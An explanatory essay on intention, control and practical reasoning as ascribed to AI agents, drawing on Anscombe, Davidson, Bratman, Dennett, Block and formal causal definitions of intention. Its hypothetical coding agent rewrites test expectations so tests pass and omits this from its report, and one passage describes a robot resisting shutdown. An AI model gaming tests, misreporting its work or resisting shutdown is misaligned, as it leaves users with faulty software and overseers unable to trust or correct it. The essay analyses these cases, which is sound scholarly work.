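# Intention, control and practical reasoning in AI systems: when they can be ascribed, and to what

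## What do intention, control and practical reasoning mean?

The philosophy of action studies the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to it. Intention, control and practical reasoning are among its central terms, and philosophers developed them mostly with adult humans in mind. People now apply the same terms to AI systems, especially language-model agents. These are programs in which a language model, a system trained to continue text, also operates other software to finish a task. An ascription is a claim that a system has an intention or any other mental or agential property.

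A hypothetical case can illustrate these terms. A programmer maintains a function that calculates invoices, and three automated tests of it fail. In one test, the correct total for a discounted order is 90, but the function returns 100. The programmer tells a coding agent to make the failing tests pass. The agent changes a line in the function, runs the tests and gets the same three failures. It then opens the test file, replaces 90 with 100, and changes the expected values in the other two tests to match the function's output. All the tests now pass, but the function still overcharges customers. In its closing message, the agent reports that the tests pass and doesn't mention that it edited the test file.

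On finding out, the programmer might say that the agent wanted to pass the tests, decided to ignore the point of the request, or misunderstood it. The choice of explanation matters in practice because a clearer request may fix a misunderstanding, whereas an agent that pursues a passing result by any available route may find another once someone locks the test file. It also affects who is responsible for the overcharged customers, and what a developer can claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

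### Behaviour and action

A log of the session would record the coding agent's behaviour: the files it opened, the characters it changed and the order of the changes. Action is a narrower category than behaviour. To illustrate it, Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, contrasts raising a hand in greeting with the hand rising because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain, and kicking with the leg jerking when a doctor taps the knee. His parallel for machines contrasts an output from a learned process with one from a circuit glitch. If a disk fault had changed 90 to 100, nobody would ask what the coding agent was trying to do. But Wong adds that this distinction does not yet show that the learned output is active in any substantial sense.

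For human adults, philosophers usually ask only whether a particular behaviour was an action. Wong argues that with unfamiliar systems, one must first ask whether the system can act at all. Calling a system a "coding agent" does not answer that question. As Wong points out, the standard AI textbook by Russell and Norvig defines the field as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, but does not defend the premise.

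Definitions of "agent" vary widely in what they require. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts a narrow notion, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions that arise within the system, with a broad one, which requires only that a system be distinct from its surroundings and actively regulate its exchanges with them according to some norm or goal of its own. A biological cell meets the broad standard. Longin prefers a graded scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action also distinguishes several levels: involuntary behaviour, goal-directed activity such as a spider's, intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-conscious human agents. So one can accept that the coding agent's behaviour was goal-directed without accepting that it was intentional.

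A single action has many true descriptions. The coding agent typed "100", edited a test, made a test pass and hid a fault from the programmer, all with the same keystrokes. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that is "intentional under some description". So we cannot answer "did it do that intentionally?" until we specify which description "that" stands for.

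### Three accounts of intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from three ways we talk about intention. The programmer may intend to release the software on Friday, may start the agent with the intention of clearing the failures, and may type the instruction intentionally. Much of the disagreement among philosophers is about which of these to explain first.

In "Actions, Reasons and Causes" (1963), **Davidson** began with the reason for which someone acts, which he called a primary reason. It consists of a pro-attitude (a desire, an urge, a sense of duty or any other attitude in favour of actions of some kind) and a belief that the action is of that kind. The pair rationalises the action, meaning that it shows what the agent saw in favour of the action. In the coding case, the pair would be a pro-attitude towards whatever gets the tests to pass and a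 belief that replacing the figures will do it. In Davidson's own example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unwittingly alerts a burglar. The man lit the room intentionally, but he had no pro-attitude or belief that would rationalise alerting the burglar.

Davidson also required the pair to cause the action. People often have several reasons for an action but act on only one, and he thought that only causation could pick out that one, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*. A programmer may have both curiosity and a deadline as reasons to try the agent, but if she tried it only because of the deadline, curiosity does not explain what she did. Not every kind of causation is enough, however. If a man intends to shake as a signal to an accomplice, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes, his intention has caused the shaking but he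 has not shaken intentionally. Philosophers still dispute whether anyone can specify the right kind of causal path.

**Anscombe** (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person replies "I did not know I was doing that" or if the movement was involuntary, but it still applies if the reply is "for no particular reason". On this view, calling an action intentional places it in an order of reasons rather than reporting an extra feature that accompanied it. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach strikingly social, since it explains intention through an exchange between people, whereas Davidson explained it through mental causes.

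Anscombe's main example is a man at a pump. By moving his arm, he works the pump, fills a house's water supply and poisons the people inside. If he is asked why he is moving his arm, and then why he is pumping, his answers form a series in which each description gives the intention in the one before. The coding agent's series would run from typing "100", to making the test agree with the function, to getting the test to pass, to doing what the programmer asked. Hiding the fault may not belong to the series. Anscombe considers a pumper who knows that the water is poisoned but says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. In her account, this is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the same poisoning as intentional, though not intended, because the man foresaw it. So even a full record of what the coding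 agent represented, if we could get one, would not settle whether it hid the fault intentionally.

**Bratman** (1984) started from intentions about the future. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he wrote that "we are planning creatures" and took intentions to be the elements of plans, distinct from any bundle of desires and beliefs. His test case for the difference is consistency. Someone can sensibly want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend both.

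*Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 1992) gives two reasons for forming intentions about the future instead of deciding each thing as it comes up: deliberation takes time and effort, and people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. Both purposes require intentions to be fairly stable. An intention controls conduct when the time comes, and until then it resists reconsideration, though not absolutely. For example, a theatregoer who finds the tickets slightly more expensive than expected may reasonably go in anyway, even if she would have chosen a concert had she been deciding afresh, because reconsidering would itself take time and effort.

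Bratman also denied that doing something intentionally always requires an intention to do exactly that. He imagined a player who tries to hit a target in each of two video games at once, knowing that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both. If she hits one through skill, she hits it intentionally. But she cannot have intended to hit it, because by symmetry she would also have intended to hit the other, and those intentions would conflict with her knowledge that she cannot hit both. Instead, she intended to try for each. On this view, the claim that an agent edited the tests intentionally and the claim that it had an intention to edit them need separate support.

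Most of the debate about AI fits a working definition close to Bratman's, in which an intention is a state that settles what a system will do, guides its steps towards that end and resists casual revision. Whether models contain such states is an empirical question. Davidson's account focuses instead on what caused the edit, and Anscombe's on the order of reasons that the edit belongs to.

### Practical reasoning

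Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, and it ends in an action or an intention. Theoretical reasoning ends in a belief. One inference from the coding case shows the form:

- The tests are to pass.
- They will pass if the figures in the test file match the function's output.
- Replacing 90 with 100, and the other two figures likewise, will make them match.
- So: replace the figures.

Anscombe held that practical reasoning starts from something wanted, at some distance from the particular action, and works towards a means within reach. It does not prove that one ought to act. The steps of the inference above are in order, but the programmer would object to its first line because it states her end incompletely. She wanted a correct function, and the tests were her way of checking for one.

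Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, recounts an image of Anscombe's that illustrates the coding agent's mistake. A shopper carries a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the list and the basket disagree, the shopper changes the basket, while the detective changes the list. A software test is like the shopper's list, because it sets a standard for the code to meet. The coding agent treated the test like the detective's list, as a record that should match the code.

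Bratman explains how plans affect such inferences. A plan is partial at first, and it raises problems for further reasoning to solve. In his example, he intends to fly home on Sunday and must work out how to get to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he also plans to see a friend that afternoon, so he rules the limousine out before weighing cost against convenience. If the coding agent had already intended to leave the test file alone, that intention would likewise have ruled out changing it. Plans must also be means-end coherent. It is irrational to intend an end, believe that some step is necessary for it, and not intend the step. An agent can resolve this by intending the step or by giving up the end.

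On Anscombe's account, practical reasoning describes an order among the things done. She thought it absurd to set it out in full as a record of psychological events, and it would be a mistake to picture it as a string of sentences running through somebody's head. Other philosophers require more. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) discusses Paul Boghossian's view that a person reasons only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. Buckner's earlier work, by contrast, sets a minimum requirement that animals without language can meet.

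### Agential control and human control

"Control" has two easily confused meanings in discussions of AI. Agential control is a system's control over its own actions. Physiologists similarly distinguish an inflexible reflex from the flexible, goal-directed behaviour of a whole organism. The coding agent shows at least outward signs of flexibility, since it ran the tests after its first change and tried something else when they failed. Human control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop a system. The programmer has it if she can limit which files the agent may write to, review each change, or end the session.

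More agential control in a system does not have to mean less human control over it. A script that overwrites the same three figures every night has almost no agential control, and people also have little control over it if nobody remembers where it runs. A very capable coding agent could have a good deal of agential control while its users keep control over it by approving every edit before it is made.

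### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one predicts from its material make-up and the laws of physics, which for the coding agent would mean tracing currents through chips. In the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as designed and predicts from its function. For example, one expects a test runner to print a list of failures because programmers built it to. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. A user takes this stance when she thinks, "It wants those tests to pass and it knows it can write to the test file, so I had better check that file." Philosophers dispute whether a successful prediction of this kind describes anything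 real in the system.

### The parts of a language-model agent

The coding agent, treated so far as a single thing, has several parts. At its core are the weights, the trained numbers that define a model. Millière and Buckner describe how developers produce them. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights over an internet-scale body of text and code, so that the model gets better at assigning probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training on sample conversations, and on answers that people have ranked, makes it usable as an assistant. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that such a model only predicts tokens, because that confuses the objective it was trained on with a full description of what it does.

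Weights stored on a disk do nothing until a computer runs them. An instance is one running copy of the model with its own context, which is the text it is working from at that moment. In the example, the context holds the programmer's instruction, the contents of the files and the output of the tests. A company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once, each with a different context. The character is the speaker that the model presents in a conversation. It is usually a helpful assistant with a name and a manner, but the same weights can present a different character, such as a pirate, if a user asks for one.

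A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold, the software around the model, turns some of that text into actions. When the model writes a command to open a file, the scaffold passes the command to a tool such as a file editor, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The coding agent moved from the function to the test file through this loop. The scaffold may also keep a memory, such as a file of notes that it feeds into later sessions. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is text that a model produces for itself before it answers or acts. In the coding case, the model might write in its trace that changing the three totals would be quickest.

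When the programmer complains that "it" wanted the tests to pass, "it" could refer to any of these parts or to the whole system. They differ in ways that matter to the complaint. For example, the instance had the test file in its context, while the weights did not change from the first command to the last.

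## What does ascribing an intention add to a description of behaviour?

Saying that the coding agent intended to get the tests to pass goes beyond the log of its session. It is hard to see how far, because ordinary descriptions of behaviour already imply something about psychology. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Ned Block points out that the same motions could be a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on their mental cause. "Edited the test" is a little like "threw" in this respect. A more neutral description is that the characters "90" in a file became "100".

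### Every record fits some goal

Many goals would explain the same neutral record of behaviour. The agent's keystrokes fit the goal of passing the tests, but they also fit the goal of making two files agree, or of ending the session in few steps.

Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, gives this problem an exact form. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and begins by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

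The set of goals that fit a system's behaviour always includes a useless one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere, since all policies collect the same total. The hypothesis that a system wants nothing therefore fits any record of its behaviour. It is just as easy to construct a goal that fits, by assigning a reward of 1 to each action the system took and 0 to anything else. The observed behaviour is then optimal whatever it was, so this method would ascribe even to a falling stone the goal of following its path.

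More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward cannot be identified even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They offer a resolution for problems with entropy regularisation, in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random. How often such an agent chooses one action over another then indicates how much better that action is for it. But this resolution assumes that the system chooses in this way, and that assumption needs its own support.

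Saying that an agent's behaviour is "consistent with" wanting something means very little, because an ascription gets its content from what it rules out.

### Predictions, substitutes and contrasts

Three explanations of the edited tests fit the log, but they differ on what would happen in circumstances the programmer has not tried.

| Explanation | If the test file is read-only | If the programmer adds that the discounted order must come to 90 |
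|---|---|---|
| The agent intends to get a passing result by any route | It looks for another route, such as code that returns the expected totals for these three orders only | It may still take the quickest way to a pass |
| The agent intends to correct the software, and took the figures in the tests to be out of date | It reports that the tests need changing | It goes back to the function |
| The agent has a habit of copying actual results into failing tests | It attempts the same edit and gets an error | It makes the same edit |

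The read-only file is the more telling case. When one means fails and the system finds another that leads to the same result, the goal explains something that a list of its earlier movements would not. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, makes this a condition on intentional explanation. An animal seeks food in many different ways, triggered by different sensory inputs. He thinks it incredible that a physiological account would group these behaviours together without also including behaviour unrelated to food. They are all ways of getting food, and someone who sees this can make predictions that would otherwise be impossible. A thermostat has only one way of raising the temperature, closing a switch, so saying that it wants the room to be warmer picks out no pattern that its wiring diagram doesn't already show.

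Ascribing an intention also helps explain why a system did one thing rather than another. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, draws on Tim Miller's point that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The programmer wants to know why the agent changed the tests rather than the discount calculation. A complete account of the computation would show how the keystrokes came about, but it would not single out what made the difference between these two options. On List's analysis, when we explain an action by an intention, we assume that the system had several options, somehow evaluated them in the light of a goal, and chose one on that basis. These assumptions go beyond what the log contains, but some can be checked. If the agent edited the tests because that was quicker, it should act differently when the real fix is made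 trivially easy.

### Dennett and List on what a successful prediction shows

Philosophers disagree over what an ascription establishes once it passes these checks. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett counts any system as an intentional system if people can predict and explain its performance from the intentional stance, "whatever its innards". *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), an essay by Stephen Stich, quotes him as holding that one settles this pragmatically, without asking whether the object really has beliefs and intentions, and that some computers therefore "undeniably are" intentional systems. Dennett didn't think this made the matter arbitrary, because anyone can find the patterns that beliefs and desires pick out in behaviour, and how well they predict is an objective question. He denied only that some further fact, beyond these patterns, determines whether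 a system really has beliefs and intentions.

List finds this too much a matter of interpretation and proposes a realist reading. He treats the success of an intentional explanation as an indicator of agency, not its definition. His driving licence indicates that he can drive, but it isn't what makes him able to. Similarly, the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists. On this reading, if we can explain a system well from the intentional stance, we have evidence of a capacity that the system has whether or not anyone is interpreting it. The evidence is stronger if we cannot explain the system adequately without that stance.

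For many everyday purposes, the two views have the same practical implications. They differ when investigators open the system up and find a mechanism that looks nothing like the pursuit of a goal. On Dennett's 1988 formulation, the discovery makes no difference as long as the predictions continue to hold. On List's view, it can overturn the ascription, because evidence can mislead. List's view suits a field in which researchers examine the insides of models and expect the results to matter, but he must also explain what the capacity consists in. His answer is functional: beliefs are representations of how things are, and desires are representations of a state to bring about. He agrees with Levinstein and Herrmann, two philosophers who have written on belief in language models, that whether AI systems have such states is largely an empirical matter.

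List argues that a lower-level description of a system doesn't make a higher-level one false. For example, a computer can be running a spreadsheet while electricity flows through its chips. On this view, the fact that a system runs an algorithm doesn't rule out its having intentions.

The comparison with gravity is imperfect, however, because an AI system's behaviour may have several competing explanations. Gravity is a good inference because nothing else explains falling bodies and planetary orbits nearly as well, so whether to ascribe an intention to an AI system should depend on how well that explains its behaviour compared with the alternatives. List argues that we should not attribute free will to a system unless viewing it as a choice-making agent is "explanatorily clearly superior" to not doing so. In his account, free will requires alternative possibilities and causal control as well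 as intentional agency, but the same rule is sensible for intention alone.

List compares intentional and mechanical descriptions of two simple machines. One can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating, but a mechanical description works as well and is by some standards simpler. One can describe a chess computer as considering the legal moves and choosing the one that scores best on some objective function, or as a deterministic system whose states are positions on the board, with a rule that takes each position to the next. List concludes that ascribing free will to either machine would be an over-interpretation.

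The verdict on the thermostat seems right, but the one on the chess computer is less clear. There are far too many positions for anyone to write out the rule position by position. The practical way to state it is "go to the position that maximises the objective function", which brings the goal back in. List concedes in a footnote that someone might argue this way. He also remarks that a system may qualify if it is so complex that non-intentional explanations are practically infeasible. This raises a further difficulty, because feasibility depends on investigators' tools, and better tools could take a system below the threshold without changing anything in it. A realist can accept this, since the evidence would have changed, not the capacity. But it means that our ignorance of how a model works should not count for much by itself in favour of ascribing intentions to it.

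### Calculating whether a system is an agent

Whether one description is "clearly superior" to another is a judgement, which Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) try to replace with a number in *Agents and Devices*. They compare two ways of describing any system that receives inputs and returns outputs. Describing the system as a *device* means stating directly which outputs follow which inputs. Describing it as an *agent* means stating a goal and deriving the outputs from what would best achieve that goal in the system's environment. The model allows the agent to take a wrong step with some probability.

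The calculation then goes as follows. Each device in a chosen set assigns a probability to the outputs that the observer recorded, given the inputs. Averaging these, with a prior weight for each device, gives a figure $M_d$ for devices as a whole. The same procedure over a set of goals gives $M_g$ for agents. If the observer begins with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

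A simplified example shows where the evidence comes from. A robot is at the left end of a wide corridor with a charging point at the right end. The agent hypothesis is that the robot seeks the charging point, and the device hypothesis is that it always moves right. In the open corridor, each step to the right has a probability of 0.9 under both hypotheses. Ten such steps therefore have the same probability under both, $0.9^{10}$ or about 0.35, so the odds between the hypotheses are still 1 to 1, and a hundred more steps to the right would not change them.

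Then someone puts a crate in the robot's path, and the robot takes five sideways steps to go round it. Each step has a probability of 0.9 under the agent hypothesis and 0.05 under the device hypothesis, so each multiplies the odds in favour of the agent hypothesis by 18. Together, the five steps multiply those odds by $18^5$, or about 1.9 million. No number of steps along a clear path would support the agent hypothesis as strongly.

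The figure of 1.9 million depends on which devices we list. Suppose we add "moves right, and follows the edge of any obstacle", and give it a thousandth of the prior weight among devices. Like the agent hypothesis, it gives each step of the detour a probability of 0.9. The odds in favour of the agent then fall to about 1,000 to 1, and they stay near there however many crates the robot gets round. We would need a different test to distinguish the edge-follower from the agent, such as moving the charging point.

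Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent's possible goals were the four balloons. The possible devices reacted only to the cell in front and to their own last move, which still allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The method strongly favoured a device when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps and when it turned at each wall it met. It favoured an agent by about 940 to 1 when the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The factor was much larger when the triangle took a clumsy 66-step route to the blue balloon, where 36 steps would have been enough, because no simple reactive rule would have got it there.

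Two of the other runs show how much the result depends on the possibilities the observer considers. In one, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The method classed it as an agent if the model allowed for agents occasionally changing goals, and as a device otherwise. In the other, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps. Both kinds of description fitted badly, but the formula doesn't include "neither" as an option, and it gave a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device.

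The choice of prior weights raises a deeper problem. A natural scheme favours shorter descriptions, halving the weight with every extra bit of program. But a device's program can contain a planner, so any agent can be rewritten as a device by including the planner's code. That code has a fixed length, which limits how much more probable the agent description can become than the device description. Penalising devices for computing time as well removes this limit, but agents' planning goes unpenalised, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this with a heavier penalty on the length of the goal. They accept that an observer cannot determine the right scheme from the behaviour, and call the result a subjective probability, relative to the observer's background knowledge and biases.

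The method also does not show which system has the goal. The experimenters could choose the triangle's moves, so when the triangle "went for" the magenta balloon, the goal could have been theirs. The calculation takes the system under study as given, so it is better evidence that a goal shaped the trajectory than that the moving object had one. For a language-model agent, there is also no short list of candidate goals and no agreed set of devices, so the method is unlikely to give a single trustworthy number. It is still useful to look for circumstances in which the competing explanations give very different probabilities.

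### Could a machine without intentions produce the same behaviour?

Every test so far has compared behaviour with behaviour. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine meant to show that no test of this kind could be enough. The number of strings of sentences that two people could type to each other in an hour is very large but finite. A large team of programmers stores those in which the second person's contributions are sensible, perhaps by imagining how a particular person would reply. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three sentences, and so on.

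Block's machine would answer sensibly whatever the judge typed. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. His subject is intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, but the argument adapts easily to intention. A coding agent could, in principle, be a table that lists complete session histories, each with the next command beside it. If the programmer locked the test file, the table would have an entry for that too, with a command that starts on another route. The table would pass every test of flexibility that anyone could run within its time limit, although nothing in it weighs one route against another.

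Block accepts that his machine could not be built. He calculates that if there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, the number of strings is $10^{1500}$, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that this doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. This seems right, and it affects Dennett and List differently. An imaginary table that is just as predictable is a real problem if predictability makes something an intentional system by definition. It does little harm if predictability is evidence, since a table too large for the universe is not a serious rival explanation of any actual system.

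Responding to an early version of Block's paper in 1978, Dennett suggested that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly *by a method that averts an exponential explosion of search*, in which each extra step multiplies the resources required. The table fails this condition. Block answered that the amendment concedes his main point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also questioned what "averts" means. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people may not qualify as intelligent, since human brains may only postpone it for long enough. If it means postponing the explosion, some economical variant of the table might qualify too. Dennett's reply protects his view in practice, but it makes internal processing relevant to whether a system is intelligent.

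Others object that any machine's intelligence could be said to belong to its programmers. Block answers by asking where the particular response came from. If his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in reply to that same conversation. A machine with general methods of learning and problem-solving would be different, even if people had built those methods in. He compares the table with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. Block says in a note that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because it echoes its programmers. A table produced by cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo, would be just as stupid.

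*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) disputes that judgement. McDermott argues that people look at the trivial lookup program when they should be looking at the table. Suppose cognitive science one day produces a computational model of Aunt Bertha, and we would grant it beliefs and intentions. Over one hour, the model can pass through only finitely many states. An automatic procedure could write out in advance how it would move among them for every possible input. The result would be Block's table, and no actors or programmers would have to think up the replies. McDermott regards the table as an "optimized" version of the model, with the same intelligence and a shorter life. If the model has mental states, he says, we should be willing to grant them to the table too.

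McDermott's argument does show that calling a system a table settles nothing. It is less persuasive about intention, at least on the working definition of an intention as a state that guides a system's steps towards an end. Changing a planner's goal changes what it does in a great many situations at once, whereas changing one entry in the table leaves the entries for other situations as they were. The table holds the right command for each situation, but no single state produces a whole family of commands. Its behaviour would therefore show the unity that Bennett found in the animal's ways of seeking food, but its workings would lack it. McDermott could answer that the planner's goal has been spread over the table instead of removed. Whether that answer is good enough depends on how strictly one reads "state".

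For actual systems, the more worrying rival is a hybrid that Block mentions in passing. It combines a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Block thought such a machine might do about as well in conversation as most people do, and it would be small enough to exist. A model trained on a vast amount of code could similarly have absorbed many ways of turning a failing test into a passing one, along with rough cues for when to use each. If the programmer locked a file, the model would switch to another route, as long as the blockage resembled one in its training. A tester could detect this by blocking the route in a way that the training data is unlikely to have covered.

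## Can intention be defined so that it can be tested?

A tester who locks a file or blocks a route needs to know which changes in behaviour would be evidence of an intention, and which intention they would indicate. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition for this purpose. It covers the intention *with which* an agent acts, but not intentions for the future. According to the thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the textbook writers Shoham and Leyton-Brown called the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell", and researchers still have no agreed definition.

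The basic rule compares the agent's action with another it could have taken. Suppose we guarantee that the alternative would also bring about a certain outcome of the original action. If that makes the alternative at least as good for the agent, the outcome was a reason for its choice, and the agent intended it.

### The delivery robot

A robot can carry a parcel across a building or stay at its dock. Its utility rises by 10 if the parcel arrives and falls by 1 if the robot makes the trip. The noise its wheels make does not affect its utility.

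| | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 9 | 0 |
| The parcel will arrive whatever the robot does | 9 | 10 |
| The corridor will be noisy whatever the robot does | 9 | 0 |

As things are, the robot goes. If the parcel will arrive anyway, staying is better, so the robot intended the delivery. Guaranteed noise leaves it with exactly the same reason to go, so the noise was a side effect, even if the robot was certain that it would make some. (Some legal definitions also count near-certain side effects as indirectly intended.)

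Under this rule, an agent can also intend the means to its goal. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to get beans, work an espresso machine and avoid being switched off before it can fetch a coffee. If nobody could switch it off, it would have no reason to resist. So if it does resist, it intends to stay on, although it values only the coffee. Safety researchers call a goal like this an instrumental goal.

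### From the rule to the formula

The full definition uses a *structural causal influence model*, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The robot's choice is a decision variable, the parcel's arrival and the noise are chance variables, and the robot's gains and losses are utility variables. Functions specify how each variable other than the decision depends on the variables that point to it. Background variables supply the randomness, and a *setting* is one complete assignment of values to them. The agent's policy can depend only on what the agent can observe.

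Much of the formal framework for defining intention comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They describe an agent by its utilities, the causal models it considers possible and the probabilities it gives them. To test whether the agent intended an outcome, they ask whether it would still have acted if its action had made no difference to that outcome. They also noticed that this test fails when an agent has several reasons for acting.

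In their example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. If each death is worth 50 to him, and we ignore the risk of prison, planting the bomb yields 100. If Rufus were going to die anyway, not planting it would yield only 50, so Louis would still plant it. The simple rule therefore implies that he did not intend Rufus's death, or, by the same reasoning, Sibella's. To fix this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow a *set* of outcomes to be guaranteed together. With both deaths guaranteed, not planting the bomb also yields 100, so Louis would gain nothing by planting it, and he counts as having intended both. They also require the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would do. Otherwise the robot's noise would count as intended merely because it was put in a set with the delivery.

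Ward et al. apply the same idea to chance. Suppose that on one day in five a colleague takes the parcel across whatever the robot does, and the robot can't tell which days these are. Going yields 9 every day, while staying yields an average of 2. If we guarantee delivery on the other four days, staying yields 10. Guaranteeing it on the colleague's day as well adds nothing, so the minimality requirement leaves that day out. The robot therefore intentionally causes the delivery only on days when its trip makes a difference.

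In general, an agent that follows a policy $\pi$ intentionally causes the outcomes of some variables $\mathbf{O}$ in a setting $\mathbf{e}$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U\in\mathbf{U}}U\Big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{U\in\mathbf{U}}U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}}\Big].$$

- $\mathbf{U}$ is the set of utility variables, so the left-hand side is the total utility the agent expects from what it actually does (9 for the robot).
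- $\hat{\pi}$ comes from a *reference set*, $REF(\pi)$, of policies the agent could have followed instead. Here it is staying.
- $\mathbf{Y}$ is the set of variables whose outcomes we guarantee together. It must include $\mathbf{O}$.
- $\mathbf{W}$ lists, for each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$, the settings in which we guarantee its outcome. For every variable in $\mathbf{O}$, these must include $\mathbf{e}$.
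- $U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}}$ is the utility when, in those settings, the variables in $\mathbf{Y}$ take the values they would have had under $\pi$, whatever the agent does.

Both $\mathbf{Y}$ and the sets of settings in $\mathbf{W}$ must be minimal. For the delivery, the inequality is 9 ≤ 10, which holds. For the noise, it is 9 ≤ 2, which fails. The diagram alone also rules out the noise. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to one of its utilities, and no such path runs through the noise.

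The two definitions differ on which value of a variable the agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first identify the variables the agent intended to affect, then take the intended value to be the best one the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that the agent may be unable to bring about that value. They imagine a recommender system that gains utility when a user watches, and gains most when the user falls asleep with the app running. Under the earlier definition, the system intends only the viewing that happens while the user sleeps, which it cannot cause, and not the viewing it causes by offering addictive content. Under the newer definition, it intends the viewing it causes and not the viewing that happens while the user sleeps.

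### Applying the test to the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent gains 10 if the tests pass, loses 1 by editing the test file and would lose 4 by repairing the function. Editing yields 9, repairing 6 and doing nothing 0. If the tests were going to pass anyway, doing nothing would yield 10 and the agent would not have edited the file, so it intended the tests to pass. If the programmer were never going to learn of the fault, editing would still yield the most, so hiding the fault was a side effect of the edit. Leaving the edit out of the closing message was a separate decision and needs its own test.

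But these utilities are invented. If we gave the agent some utility for the programmer's approval, hiding the fault could become one of its reasons, and the log would look the same. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version of the definition. They treat a system as a function $\Gamma$ that returns a policy for each version of its environment $\mathcal{M}$. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing it changes the policy,

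$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}}),$$

with the same minimality requirements. In the coding case, the programmer could set up the test runner to report a pass on those three tests whatever the files contain, make sure that the agent knows this, and see whether it still edits them.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system chooses an optimal policy under every intervention and prefers its original policy to the alternative only when the original brings strictly more utility. The second assumption deals with ties. Suppose a parcel was going to arrive anyway and making the trip would not lower the robot's utility. If the robot still went, its behaviour would not reveal that delivery had been its reason for going.

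The behavioural version is very permissive. A thermostat leaves the heating off when sunshine warms the room, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent. The test therefore distinguishes intended outcomes from side effects once we have decided to treat something as an agent, but it does not settle whether we should.

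### Results from a game and from language models

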